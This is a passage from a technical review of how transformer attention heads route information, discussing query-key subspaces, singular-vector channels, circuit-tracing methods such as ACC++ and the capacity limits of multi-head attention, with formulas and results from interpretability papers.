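Here $z_q$ and $z_k$ each concatenate the two codes, and $M$ and $N$ place the two embedding matrices side by side. Each entry of $G$ measures how strongly one query coordinate interacts with one key coordinate. Changing the basis of the head's query and key space leaves $G$ unchanged, so it is a good place to look for the cross terms that the separation test rules out.

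When the Gaussian codes fitted into the head, $G$ had a strong diagonal, so each coordinate interacted mainly with its own counterpart. Lee and colleagues call this a feature split. They had defined the first code as one feature with several dimensions, but the head seemed to treat each coordinate as a separate feature. That reading goes a little further than a diagonal can support. If the entries on the diagonal are equal, the score is an ordinary dot product between the codes, which has no preferred axes. Only clearly unequal entries would show that the head distinguishes particular coordinates. (With codes of +1s and −1s, $G$ was less regular and no longer symmetric.)

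When the two codes together had more entries than the head had dimensions, $G$ showed off-diagonal interactions, including some between the codes. A head of dimension 8 can match at most eight coordinates without cross terms, so it cannot separately match all ten entries of two five-entry codes. It could have ignored two coordinates and kept the other eight separate, but the trained heads mixed them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this workable, because a correct match only has to score higher than the other keys, so small errors in the scores matter little. With this mixing, the ranks their method recovers are no longer reliable and the subspaces are no longer separate.

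### Categories in filter heads

Nobody knows the true features of a language model or how the model embeds them, so $G$ isn't available to inspect. Lee and colleagues therefore chose behaviours for which other researchers had already proposed a feature.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that pick out items of a given kind from a list. These heads attend to the fruit when the prompt asks for a fruit, and to the vehicle when it asks for a vehicle. The researchers copied the heads' query vectors from a prompt about fruit into a prompt that had a new list and asked for something else. In 86% of such transplants between object categories, the item matching the copied query became the model's top choice from the new list. With the same heads, the rate was 84% for picking people by profession,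 about 50% for nationality and only 4% for rhyming words. The heads' queries therefore encode what to look for, but only for some kinds of criteria.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that replacing the query of a single filter head often had too weak an effect to change the answer, since other filter heads and backup mechanisms could counteract it. Filter heads had little influence when the question came before the list. In that case, the model relied more on a second strategy, marking each item as a match or a mismatch as it read the list.

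Lee and colleagues looked for the part of query-key space that encodes category. They gave Llama 3.1-8B 2,000 prompts, each listing items from several categories and ending with a request for one category. They kept the three heads that most favoured the requested items. The query came from the last token, the matching keys from items in the requested category, and the non-matching keys from the other items. The contrastive covariance had rank 1 for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries).

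It is tempting to conclude that the head represents each category by a single direction. But the method could give rank 1 here for another reason. We can split the contrastive covariance into two parts:

$$\Delta C = \bar{q}\,(\bar{k}^+ - \bar{k}^-)^\top + \operatorname{Cov}(q,\; k^+ - k^-)$$

The bars denote averages. In the lookup task the average query was zero, so the first part was zero and the rank came entirely from the second. When every prompt asks for fruit, the queries are probably all similar, so the first part dominates. That part has rank 1 whatever the head does, because it is the product of one column and one row. The result shows that a single direction separates the average fruit key from the average non-fruit key, but not how many dimensions the head uses to represent fruit.

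The evidence is better for the five directions taken together. Keys and queries projected onto the space these directions span clustered by category, and the key and query clusters for the same category lined up. With 13 categories, keys for related ones, such as countries, states and cities, lay near one another. In 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped a requested item's coordinates in this space with those of an item from another category. This moved attention towards the other item much more than swaps in random five-dimensional subspaces did. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the keys must also contain other information that the head uses.

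### Order and identity in binding heads

The second behaviour is tracking which things belong together. A prompt states that the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z and so on for nine pairs, and then asks which box the jam is in. Earlier research suggests that models solve this partly by order (the jam came second, so find the second box) and partly by identity (find the box mentioned with "jam"), which Lee and colleagues call the lexical mechanism. They tested nine heads in Llama that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

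The order and identity mechanisms normally point to the same box, so the contrasts have to separate them. In the order contrast, the requested object was always the same, but its place in the sequence varied. The matching key came from the box with the same place as the requested object, and the non-matching keys came from the other boxes. The identity contrast used a copy of each prompt with a different requested object, such as "pen" instead of "jam", and kept the box and its place the same.

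The order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical subspace rank 9 or 10. Both results are more informative than the rank-1 categories. In the order contrast, every place serves as both a match and a mismatch, so the average keys for matches and mismatches should be about equal, and the first part of the formula above should nearly disappear. Nine unrelated markers would need about eight dimensions, so a rank of 2 or 3 means that the head doesn't give each place its own direction. Both ranks levelled off when Lee and colleagues built the contrasts from more objects, which suggests that the lexical rank doesn't simply reflect the number of objects in a prompt, though the two numbers are close.

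A simpler method would also have found the order feature, which appears in the first few principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the queries and keys. But the principal components don't reveal the order feature's rank or locate the lexical feature.

In 1,000 test prompts, swapping the correct box's coordinates with another box's in one of the subspaces moved some of the attention, and swapping them in both moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect. The test prompts asked about objects that were not used to find the order subspace, so that subspace is not tied to one object. The two subspaces together take up at most 13 of the 128 dimensions in a Llama 3.1-8B head, so these swaps are a much more precise test than the ones in the lookup task. Lee and colleagues also ran the category and binding swaps in Qwen 3-4B.

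### Dividing up a score

The same subspaces can help explain why a head attended to a particular token. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the lexical subspace and a remainder:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{lex}} + q_{\text{rest}}$$

The score is linear in the query, so each key's score splits into three contributions, one for each part of the query. The two subspaces may overlap, so the split depends on which one is removed first. The order part has fewer dimensions, so it was removed first, and any overlap counts as order.

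In their example, the lexical part contributed more than the order part, although this may only reflect its larger number of dimensions. The split also exposed small errors that the final attention weights would hide. For example, the order part added to the score of one wrong box, and the lexical part added to the score of another. Some of the scores remained unexplained, and a single example cannot show how large this remainder usually is or what it contains. It may include a third binding mechanism from the earlier research, in which the model has already computed the right box and searches for it directly. Lee and colleagues describe this mechanism but made no contrast for it.

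The size of the remainder can also overstate its effect on attention, because part of it may be the same for every key and so have no effect. In the category and binding plots, the main direction of variation separates all the keys from all the queries, and this separation could well be such a shared offset.

The split also depends on the choice of basis, because it uses right angles in query space, which change with the basis just as the angles between keys do. Suppose a feature occupies the first coordinate of a two-dimensional query space, with $q = (1, 1)$ and $k = (1, 1)$. The score is 2, and the feature and the rest each contribute 1. Adding the second coordinate of every query to its first, and subtracting the first coordinate of every key from its second, changes the query to $(2, 1)$ and the key to $(1, 0)$ but leaves the score at 2. The feature still occupies the first coordinate,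 but it now contributes 2 and the rest contributes nothing.

Rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, allows fewer such changes but still permits rescaling. The contributions are therefore best read as describing one set of weights in one basis. The 99% rule for counting dimensions has a milder form of the same problem, because a change of basis preserves the exact rank of $\Delta C$ but alters the sizes of its components. The swaps also rely on orthogonality, but their results are better supported because they changed the actual model's attention.

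### Answer letters in Chinchilla

An earlier study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), shows how far a subspace found on one kind of prompt can carry over to others. The researchers studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions on six topics from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with answers labelled A to D. The 32 attention heads that contributed most directly to the answer included a group of "correct letter" heads. From the last token of the prompt, these heads attend to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's probability.

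They collected the queries at the last token and the keys at the four labels from 1,024 prompts, and subtracted the average query and the average key. Writing $q_\delta$ and $k_\delta$ for what remains, the score becomes

$$q \cdot k = \bar{q}\cdot\bar{k} + q_\delta\cdot\bar{k} + \bar{q}\cdot k_\delta + q_\delta\cdot k_\delta$$

The first two terms are the same for all four labels. Only the last term contained much information about which label was correct. In an SVD of the centred queries and keys, three dimensions captured about 65% to 80% of their variance. Using only those three dimensions at the labels and the last token had the same effect on the model's answers as using the full queries and keys.

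The keys for A, B, C and D formed four tight clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed towards the matching clusters but were more spread out, perhaps because the model was sometimes unsure of the answer. Any four points fit into three dimensions once we subtract their average, so we learn little about the head itself from the fact that three dimensions were enough. It is more interesting that the head needs only the differences between the labels to do its job on these questions.

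Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the subspace encoded "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts. Removing the introduction or using other separators between the answers made no significant difference. When they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, attention computed in the subspace's three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

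The keys and queries for the new labels still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they lay closer to the average. So the subspace seems to combine a general feature for an item's place in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. Testing only the original questions would have missed this. Lieberum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kind of prompts they tested, though they found largely the same behaviour on artificial multiple-choice questions that required no factual knowledge.

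### The analyst chooses the feature

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a person defining the feature by choosing matching and non-matching keys. Lieberum and colleagues did not have to name a feature before running their SVD, but their choice of prompts had much the same effect. When only the correct answer varies from prompt to prompt, the main directions of variation will tend to concern the correct answer.

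The lookup task shows why this matters. Take two Gaussian codes of equal length, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and define two new ones:

$$t = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new codes are also independent and have the same distribution as the old ones. An analyst who built the contrast around $t$ would get a subspace of the expected rank, just as with $s_1$. If $G$ is a multiple of the identity, there are no cross terms between $t$ and $u$ either, so both ways of dividing the space pass the separation test. The head computes one dot product, which gives no reason to prefer $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $t$ and $u$. A successful contrast thus shows that a subspace for the chosen feature exists, and adding a swap shows that changing it moves attention, but these results don't show that the head is made up of such subspaces.

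Successfully steering attention doesn't settle the question either, because different choices of subspace can evidently work about equally well. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar subtraction to make models attend more to text that a user has highlighted. It compares a head's keys for an answer when the prompt contains a relevant question and when it contains an irrelevant one, then stretches the keys of the highlighted text along the directions that differ. On a test of whether Qwen3-4B follows a new fact in the prompt instead of one it has memorised, this raised the score from 45.0% to 99.1%. An earlier method that analyses the relevant and irrelevant cases separately, without the subtraction, reached 99.0%.

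Stronger evidence would come from a method that finds the subspaces without researchers specifying the features in advance, as methods based on pairs of learned features are meant to do. Lee and colleagues expect two difficulties. The method would have to handle features with different numbers of dimensions, such as 2 for order and 10 for identity. It might also return several components that all make the head attend to the same token. Order and identity both do this in an ordinary prompt about boxes, so researchers can distinguish them only by using prompts in which they point to different boxes.

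## Do the singular vectors of the query-key matrix reveal its parts?

Researchers who don't want to choose features in advance can look for candidate parts in the weights. Lee and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to averages over chosen prompts, but it also works on the QK matrix itself. It splits the matrix, and therefore every score, into one term for each dimension of the head:

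$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term of the singular value decomposition is a channel that pairs a direction $u_k$ on the query side with a direction $v_k$ on the key side, both in the residual stream. A 64-dimensional head has 64 channels. We can compute them from the product of the query and key weights without running the model, and they don't depend on the arbitrary basis of the head's query-key space. The channels have no cross terms because singular vectors are orthogonal. But this is true of every matrix, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the channels correspond to anything we can describe.

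Some early results were encouraging. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Talking Heads* (2024) that the singular vectors of heads in GPT-2 could predict known interactions between heads from the weights alone. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024) applied the same decomposition to vision models and found that many pairs of singular vectors were interpretable.

### How many channels does one score need?

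*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) studies how GPT-2 small uses these channels in indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already mapped the heads involved. Name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, and S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to "John", the repeated subject.

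For each pair of tokens, Franco and Crovella calculated how much each of the 64 channels contributed to the score. They then found the largest set of contributions that adds up to zero or less and treated it as noise. For example, if a head had six channels contributing 12, 7, 3, 2, −1 and −4, the last four would add up to zero, so the rule would keep only the first two. In GPT-2 small, it usually kept 20 channels or fewer and often only 2 or 3. It also kept few channels on text unrelated to the task.

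A small count is weak evidence by itself, because the rule can also produce a small count from random numbers. If the 64 contributions were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the rule would keep only about four or five of them.

More informatively, the same channels recurred across 256 prompts, and the number each head used suited its function. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11), a previous-token head, mainly used one channel. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, consistently used about six, and name mover head 9.9 used more. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, used a broad range of channels, which it would need if it compares whole token identities. However, the prompts came from only 15 templates, so their similarity may explain some of this consistency.

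The channels also help trace where a head's input came from. Almost every earlier head writes something into the space that a later head reads, so comparing whole vectors gives a very noisy picture. Franco and Crovella instead measured how much an earlier head's output $o$ contributes along the channels in use. On the query side, with $S$ as the set of channels the rule keeps, the measure is

$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\;(u_k \cdot o)$$

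They kept the smallest group of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the total, then repeated the process for each head in the group that put more than half its attention on one token. When they started from three name movers, the most frequent connections involved 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 in the previously identified circuit that this procedure could have reached. The other ten heads could also be correct, since that circuit may have been incomplete.

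To test the connections, Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the relevant channels. Removing this part usually reduced the model's preference for the right name, and doubling it increased that preference, although the changes to the residual stream were tiny. In the cases they show in detail, removal always lowered the later head's attention score, but for some connections into name mover 9.6 it improved the model's performance. The channels therefore affect the scores as predicted, but their effect on the answer also depends on the rest of the model.

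### From scores to attention

A large contribution to an attention score has no effect on attention if it is the same for every key. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, address this with attention-causal communication (ACC). The method looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace they write to, without which a head would not have attended to a given token.

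Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define a quantity called relative attention. It is the score of one token minus the average score of the others. For the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$,

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}$$

A contribution that is the same for every key cancels in this difference. Relative attention is also linear in the scores, so one can divide it among the channels and then among the components that wrote to them. Positive relative attention is necessary for a token to get more than an equal share of the attention, but not sufficient. With scores of 4, 6 and −10, the first token has a relative attention of 6 but an attention weight of only about 0.12, because the second token has a higher score.

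The subspaces that ACC found were consistently small, and removing the signals in them affected the model's answers. The method also found "control signals" that produce attention sinks (default positions for attention, such as the first token). These signals were in the token receiving attention in GPT-2, but in the attending token in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

A successor, ACC++, works with the attention weights themselves. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe four steps:

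1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens it connects.
2. Write the residual vector of one of the tokens as a sum of the outputs of earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each singular vector. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

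The estimates in the last step come from integrated gradients, which averages an input's effect along a path from a baseline to its actual value. ACC++ handles rotary position encoding by applying the rotation to the token vectors instead of the matrix. This restores a single QK matrix for each head, but a token's projection onto a singular vector then depends on its position as well as its content.

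ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than ACC on IOI and two other tasks. In the gender-pronoun task, the model completes a sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes the end year of an event, which must be later than the start year. The table gives average circuit sizes per prompt, with components as nodes and signals as edges:

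| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC → ACC++ | Edges, ACC → ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 → 87 | 7,086 → 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 → 85 | 639 → 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 → 76 | 354 → 147 |
| Gender pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 → 8 | 806 → 7 |
| Gender pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 → 27 | 263 → 28 |
| Gender pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 → 33 | 132 → 52 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 176 → 45 | 594 → 81 |
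| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 78 → 43 | 177 → 88 |

Most signals used a single singular direction. This is stronger evidence than the earlier counts because ACC++ tests removals on the actual attention weight. But removing a set of signals can break a match even if those signals don't account for its whole score. In the first section's example, a match needed a score of about 7.9 to get a weight of 0.965 against 99 keys that scored zero. Removing 3.4 from that score brings the weight below one half, so with a threshold of one half, the method could stop there and leave more than half of the score unexplained.

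To see whether the signals meant anything, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest. They then tested whether a model acting as judge accepted the description more often for those texts than for random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test only separates meaningful signals from noise, so a vague description could pass. The low figure for Gemma, the largest of the three, suggests the method may work less well in still larger models.

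The signals also varied with the prompt. GPT-2's circuits for IOI depended strongly on the order of the names, and the heads received different signals when the order changed. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components for the task, but often with signals specific to one language. Describing a head's channels separately can therefore show differences between prompts that a single label for the head would hide.

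### Learning which directions to keep

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) select the channels by training. They decompose the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and multiply each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1. They train only the masks, penalizing them for keeping directions and for changing the model's predictions. In the OV and MLP matrices, they fill in the suppressed directions with activations from an altered prompt. In the QK matrix, they only scale the suppressed directions down, because adding similarities from the altered prompt would interfere with the original ones inside the softmax.

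| Task | Directions removed | Change in predictions (KL divergence) | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Exact match appears to be how often the masked model gives the same top answer as the original. The low figure for greater-than does not fit the paper's claim of minimal impact on performance, although the task has many valid answers, so the masked model could give a different answer that is still correct. These results come from a model with all its matrices masked, so they don't show how well the QK channels alone would do.

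Ahmad and colleagues then found that the first QK channel of name mover 9.6 strongly favours the first token in the text. The seventh scores names positively and action words such as "went" negatively, and the 28th favours names, often more strongly at their first mention. The researchers conclude that the head runs several independent computations. The preference for the first token does look like a different function, but the other two channels both help the head find names and feed into the same softmax, so they could be parts of a single computation.

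The paper's main causal test is on the OV matrix. Swapping the strengths of gender-related directions changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he", a share that rose when the researchers amplified the change. This is some evidence that singular directions can control an output, but it doesn't test whether the QK channels control routing.

### Heads that read the same subspace

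A few directions with large singular values can dominate the measure that Elhage and colleagues used for composition between heads. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare only the subspaces that heads read from and write to.

If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases for two subspaces of dimension $m$, the Projection Kernel is

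$$\text{PK} = \sum_{n=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_n = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

The angles $\theta_n$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest among directions orthogonal to those already used. The kernel is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and $m$ when they are the same. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, its expected value is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, so some overlap is expected by chance.

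In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel clearly showed the links from two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the older measure clearly showed only one. In GPT-2 small, the two measures mostly agreed across all pairs of heads but agreed little among the highest-scoring pairs. The kernel's top links included known ones, such as those from an S-inhibition head to a name mover and from previous-token heads to induction heads.

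But overlap between subspaces doesn't prove that one head uses what another writes. Head 4.7 had high scores with many later heads, which Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute to its acting as an "identity head". The links through the value weights were also mostly hard to interpret.

Song, Xu and Zhong reported in 2024 that the QK matrices of related heads in induction share a common subspace, and that these matrices can largely be interchanged between heads. This counts against treating each head's channels as belonging to that head alone. A subspace may be separate from the other subspaces within a head and still be used by several heads, so changing that part of the residual stream would affect all of them. If two heads can exchange QK matrices with little harm, the exact singular vectors of each are probably less important than the subspace they span.

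### When do singular vectors match features?

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this question in a toy model where they could see the features directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one head had to attend when the query contained one particular feature and the key contained another. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two features.

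They also prove a more general result. If $x_1$ is the feature the head looks for in the query, and the columns of $X$ are all the query-side features, then

$$u_1 \propto (X X^\top)^{-1} x_1$$

and the same holds on the key side. The singular vector points exactly along the feature when the features are spread equally in all directions, and approximately when they overlap only a little. Suppose instead that there are just two features in a plane, $f_1$ and $f_2$, at an angle of 60 degrees. A head that looks only for $f_1$ gets a singular vector 30 degrees away from $f_1$ and at right angles to $f_2$. This is a good direction for detecting $f_1$ without interference, but it isn't the direction that represents $f_1$.

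The problem is worse when a head matches several features, because singular vectors must be orthogonal even when the features aren't. Suppose a head matches each of two features with itself equally strongly, and the features are unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ with cosine similarity 0.5. Its QK matrix is $f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top$, whose singular vectors point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$ rather than along either feature, with singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. When the query and key both carry $f_1$, the first channel contributes 1.125 to the score and the second 0.125. If the key carries $f_2$ instead, the contributions are 1.125 and −0.125. The first channel supplies 90% of the score for the correct match, but it contributes equally for both keys, so only the second channel distinguishes them.

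In the toy model, training avoided this by making the relevant features orthogonal. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head matched 20 pairs of features, and all of them lined up with singular vectors. But the toy model had only one head, while GPT-2 small has 144. Together these read 9,216 query directions from a 768-dimensional stream, so the model can't make the features orthogonal for every head at once. The 20 pairs also had different target strengths. When strengths are equal, even orthogonal features can be impossible to recover. For example, the head in the first section matched three orthogonal properties with equal strength. Its three singular values are equal, so any three orthogonal directions in the same space give an equally valid decomposition.

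Franco and Crovella suggested in 2024 that a feature is more likely to be spread over a few singular vectors than to match just one. A head could then recognise more than 64 features by using different combinations of its 64 channels. Sparse scores are consistent with both this idea and one channel per feature, so the sparsity that the 2026 study confirmed in GPT-2 and Pythia doesn't show which is right. Singular vectors must be orthogonal, but parameter decomposition, the approach of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), allows rank-one pieces that aren't.

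Singular values also don't depend on which inputs occur. A channel with a singular value of 10 contributes only 0.1 to a score if the query and key each have a component of 0.1 along it, while one with a singular value of 1 contributes 9 if both components are 3. This is why Franco and Crovella's methods select channels using the model's activations on each prompt. One could instead rescale the residual stream by how much queries and keys vary in each direction before decomposing the matrix. The channels would then reflect the data better, but they would depend on the choice of text as well as the weights.

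## How many routing features fit in one head before they interfere?

A model can keep features orthogonal only where it has enough dimensions, and a single head has few. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, note that heads have stayed small in most transformers, although the residual stream has grown from 512 dimensions in the original transformer to 8,192 in a Llama model. A wider stream can hold more features, but each head still compares them using the same small number of dimensions.

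*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proposed setting each head's dimension to the input sequence length, because a smaller head can't produce every possible attention pattern. But few tasks need every pattern. Amsel and colleagues cite a proof that a dimension of about the logarithm of the sequence length is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each position attends to only a few others. The number of features a head can handle therefore depends on how many are active at once and how much overlap the task tolerates.

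### Three features in two dimensions

A two-dimensional head can match three features with their queries 120 degrees apart and each feature's key pointing in the same direction as its query. If the match strength is 4, a feature scores 4 against itself and 4 cos 120° = −2 against either of the others.

With one feature in the query and one in each of three keys, the matching key has a score of 4 and the other two have scores of −2, so the matching key gets a weight of about 0.995. Three orthogonal features at the same strength gave 0.965 in the first section. Adding 2 to every score doesn't change the softmax, and it turns the scores into 6, 0 and 0, so the head routes as if it had three orthogonal features with a strength of 6. The keys for the four answer letters in Chinchilla formed a tetrahedron in three dimensions, which is the same arrangement with one more feature.

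Interference becomes a problem when several features are active together. If the query has $a$ active features, the key has $b$, and they share $s$, the score is $6s - 2ab$. The interference term, $-2ab$, grows in magnitude with the number of active features on both sides.

| Features in the query | Features in the key | Score if orthogonal | Score at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
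| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

When the query contains features 1 and 2, a key with both scores 2 points higher than a key with only feature 1, compared with 4 points higher if the features were orthogonal. If those are the only two keys, the attention weight on the full match falls from about 0.98 to 0.88. When all three features are active, their directions cancel and the query is zero, so every key scores 0 and the head can't route.

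### What sparsity and the softmax contribute

The effect of this interference depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features is active in 1% of queries, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of queries. That rises to 2.8% if each feature is active in 10% of queries, and to 50% if each is active in half of them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this trade in small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap positively. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026)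 identifies positive overlap as the harmful kind, because an active feature can make an absent one look active. In a head with match strength 4, a key holding a neighbouring feature would score 1.24. Among five one-feature keys, the matching key would then get a weight of 0.89, compared with 0.93 if the five features were orthogonal.

The softmax tolerates overlap as long as the match wins by a wide enough margin. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses a simple bound: if the match beats every other key by at least $g$, its weight among $\ell$ keys is at least

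$$\frac{1}{1 + (\ell - 1)\,e^{-g}}$$

Guaranteeing a weight of 0.9 requires a margin of about 4.9 with 16 keys, 9.1 with 1,000 and 13.7 with 100,000. The margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) also derives this scaling.

Higher dimensions also have far more room for directions that are almost orthogonal. Suppose each of 50,000 items has a random code of 64 entries, each +1 or −1. After the usual division by $\sqrt{64}$, a code scores 8 against itself, and its scores against the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Even the highest mismatched score will usually be below 5. The matching key gets an attention weight of about 0.95 among 100 random keys and 0.64 among 1,000.

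Linear attention, which omits the softmax, would do much worse. If the raw scores were the weights, the 999 mismatches would together contribute noise of about $\sqrt{999} \approx 32$, four times the contribution of the match. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes the same build-up of noise when keys aren't orthogonal.

### How much key dimension does a list of relations need?

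Adler asks how many relations between items one attention layer can store for a given total key dimension $D_K = h\,d_k$, the number of heads times the key dimension of each. There are $m$ items and a fixed list of $m'$ directed relations, such as from each country to its capital. Given a subset of the items, the layer must find which of them are related. In the simplest case, each item has exactly one target and is the target of exactly one other item, so no item needs to attend to more than one other.

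The lower bound comes from counting. There are $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of items, so the number of possible lists is the number of ways to choose $m'$ of them. The query and key matrices contain $2\,d_{\text{model}}\,D_K$ weights, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the dimension of the residual stream. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, a layer that can be set up for any list needs at least

$$D_K \ge c\;\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}$$

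for some constant $c$. Adler proves the same bound without limiting the precision of the weights, provided that their size is bounded and a fixed margin separates related from unrelated pairs.

Storing an arbitrary list of 50,000 items with one target each takes about 708,000 bits. In a 768-dimensional stream, with one usable bit per weight, a layer would need a total key dimension of at least 461 to store it. GPT-2 small has a total key dimension of 768 per layer.

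Adler's construction nearly reaches the bound. It gives each item a random code of +1s and −1s, then uses the item's own code as its key and its target's code as its query. If every item had its own dimension in the residual stream, one head with a dimension proportional to $\log m$ would be enough.

But when $m$ is larger than $d_{\text{model}}$, the items' embeddings overlap. The head can only approximately identify the item it is reading, so each query and key also contains small amounts of other items' codes. Adler calls this leakage, and it is the reason for using more than one head.

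### Why several small heads can beat one large head

In the construction, each head is responsible for a block of $B$ items and ignores the codes of the rest. A query and a key can each pick up leakage from about $B$ items, giving $B^2$ pairs of leaks. With random signs these partly cancel, so the noise grows roughly in proportion to $B$:

$$\text{noise} \approx \frac{B}{d_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{d_k \log m}, \qquad \text{signal} = d_k$$

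To keep the noise well below the signal, $d_k$ must be at least proportional to $(B/d_{\text{model}})^2 \log m$. Halving each head's block therefore cuts the dimension it needs to a quarter but doubles the number of heads, so the total dimension halves. With 6,144 items in a 768-dimensional stream, one head would need 64 units of dimension, where a unit is some multiple of $\log m$. Two heads would need 32 units in total, four would need 16, and eight would need 8. Using more than eight heads would gain little, because each head needs about one unit to keep its codes distinguishable.

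In Adler's design, $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads need a total key dimension proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}})\log m$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant, while one head needs a total proportional to $(m/d_{\text{model}})^2\log m$. A different single-head design might do better.

The benefit also depends on combining the heads' scores nonlinearly. Adler's basic model takes the highest score from any head, so noise in one head doesn't add to the score in another. Adding the raw scores instead would be equivalent to having one large head.

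In a version closer to standard attention, each head has its own softmax and the layer sums the heads' attention weights. The key dimension that suffices then grows by another factor of $\log m$. The context must also be long compared with the number of heads, because a head's weights sum to one even when there is no relation for it to detect. Trained heads can put that weight on a default position with a small value vector, but this version has no value vectors.

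### What the experiments found

Adler trained single attention layers on 64 to 512 items with fixed random embeddings of 16 to 64 dimensions, using the highest score from any head. The layers saw 16 items at a time. For each combination, the capacity threshold was the smallest total key dimension at which an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false relations) reached 0.99 for at least one number of heads. Performance rose sharply near the threshold, which closely followed the theory:

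$$D_K^\star \approx 1.19\,\frac{m \log m}{d_{\text{model}}} \qquad (R^2 = 0.944)$$

The best number of heads also rose roughly in line with $m/d_{\text{model}}$, and the best heads had only 5 to 24 dimensions each. With 256 items in 32 dimensions, or 512 in 64, a single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any size tested. When Adler gave each item up to 16 targets, the threshold varied with the number of relations, not the number of items.

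Using several heads was still an advantage when the layer had a softmax and when it had to retrieve a value. In the retrieval task, most of this advantage disappeared when 64 items had 32 dimensions instead of 16.

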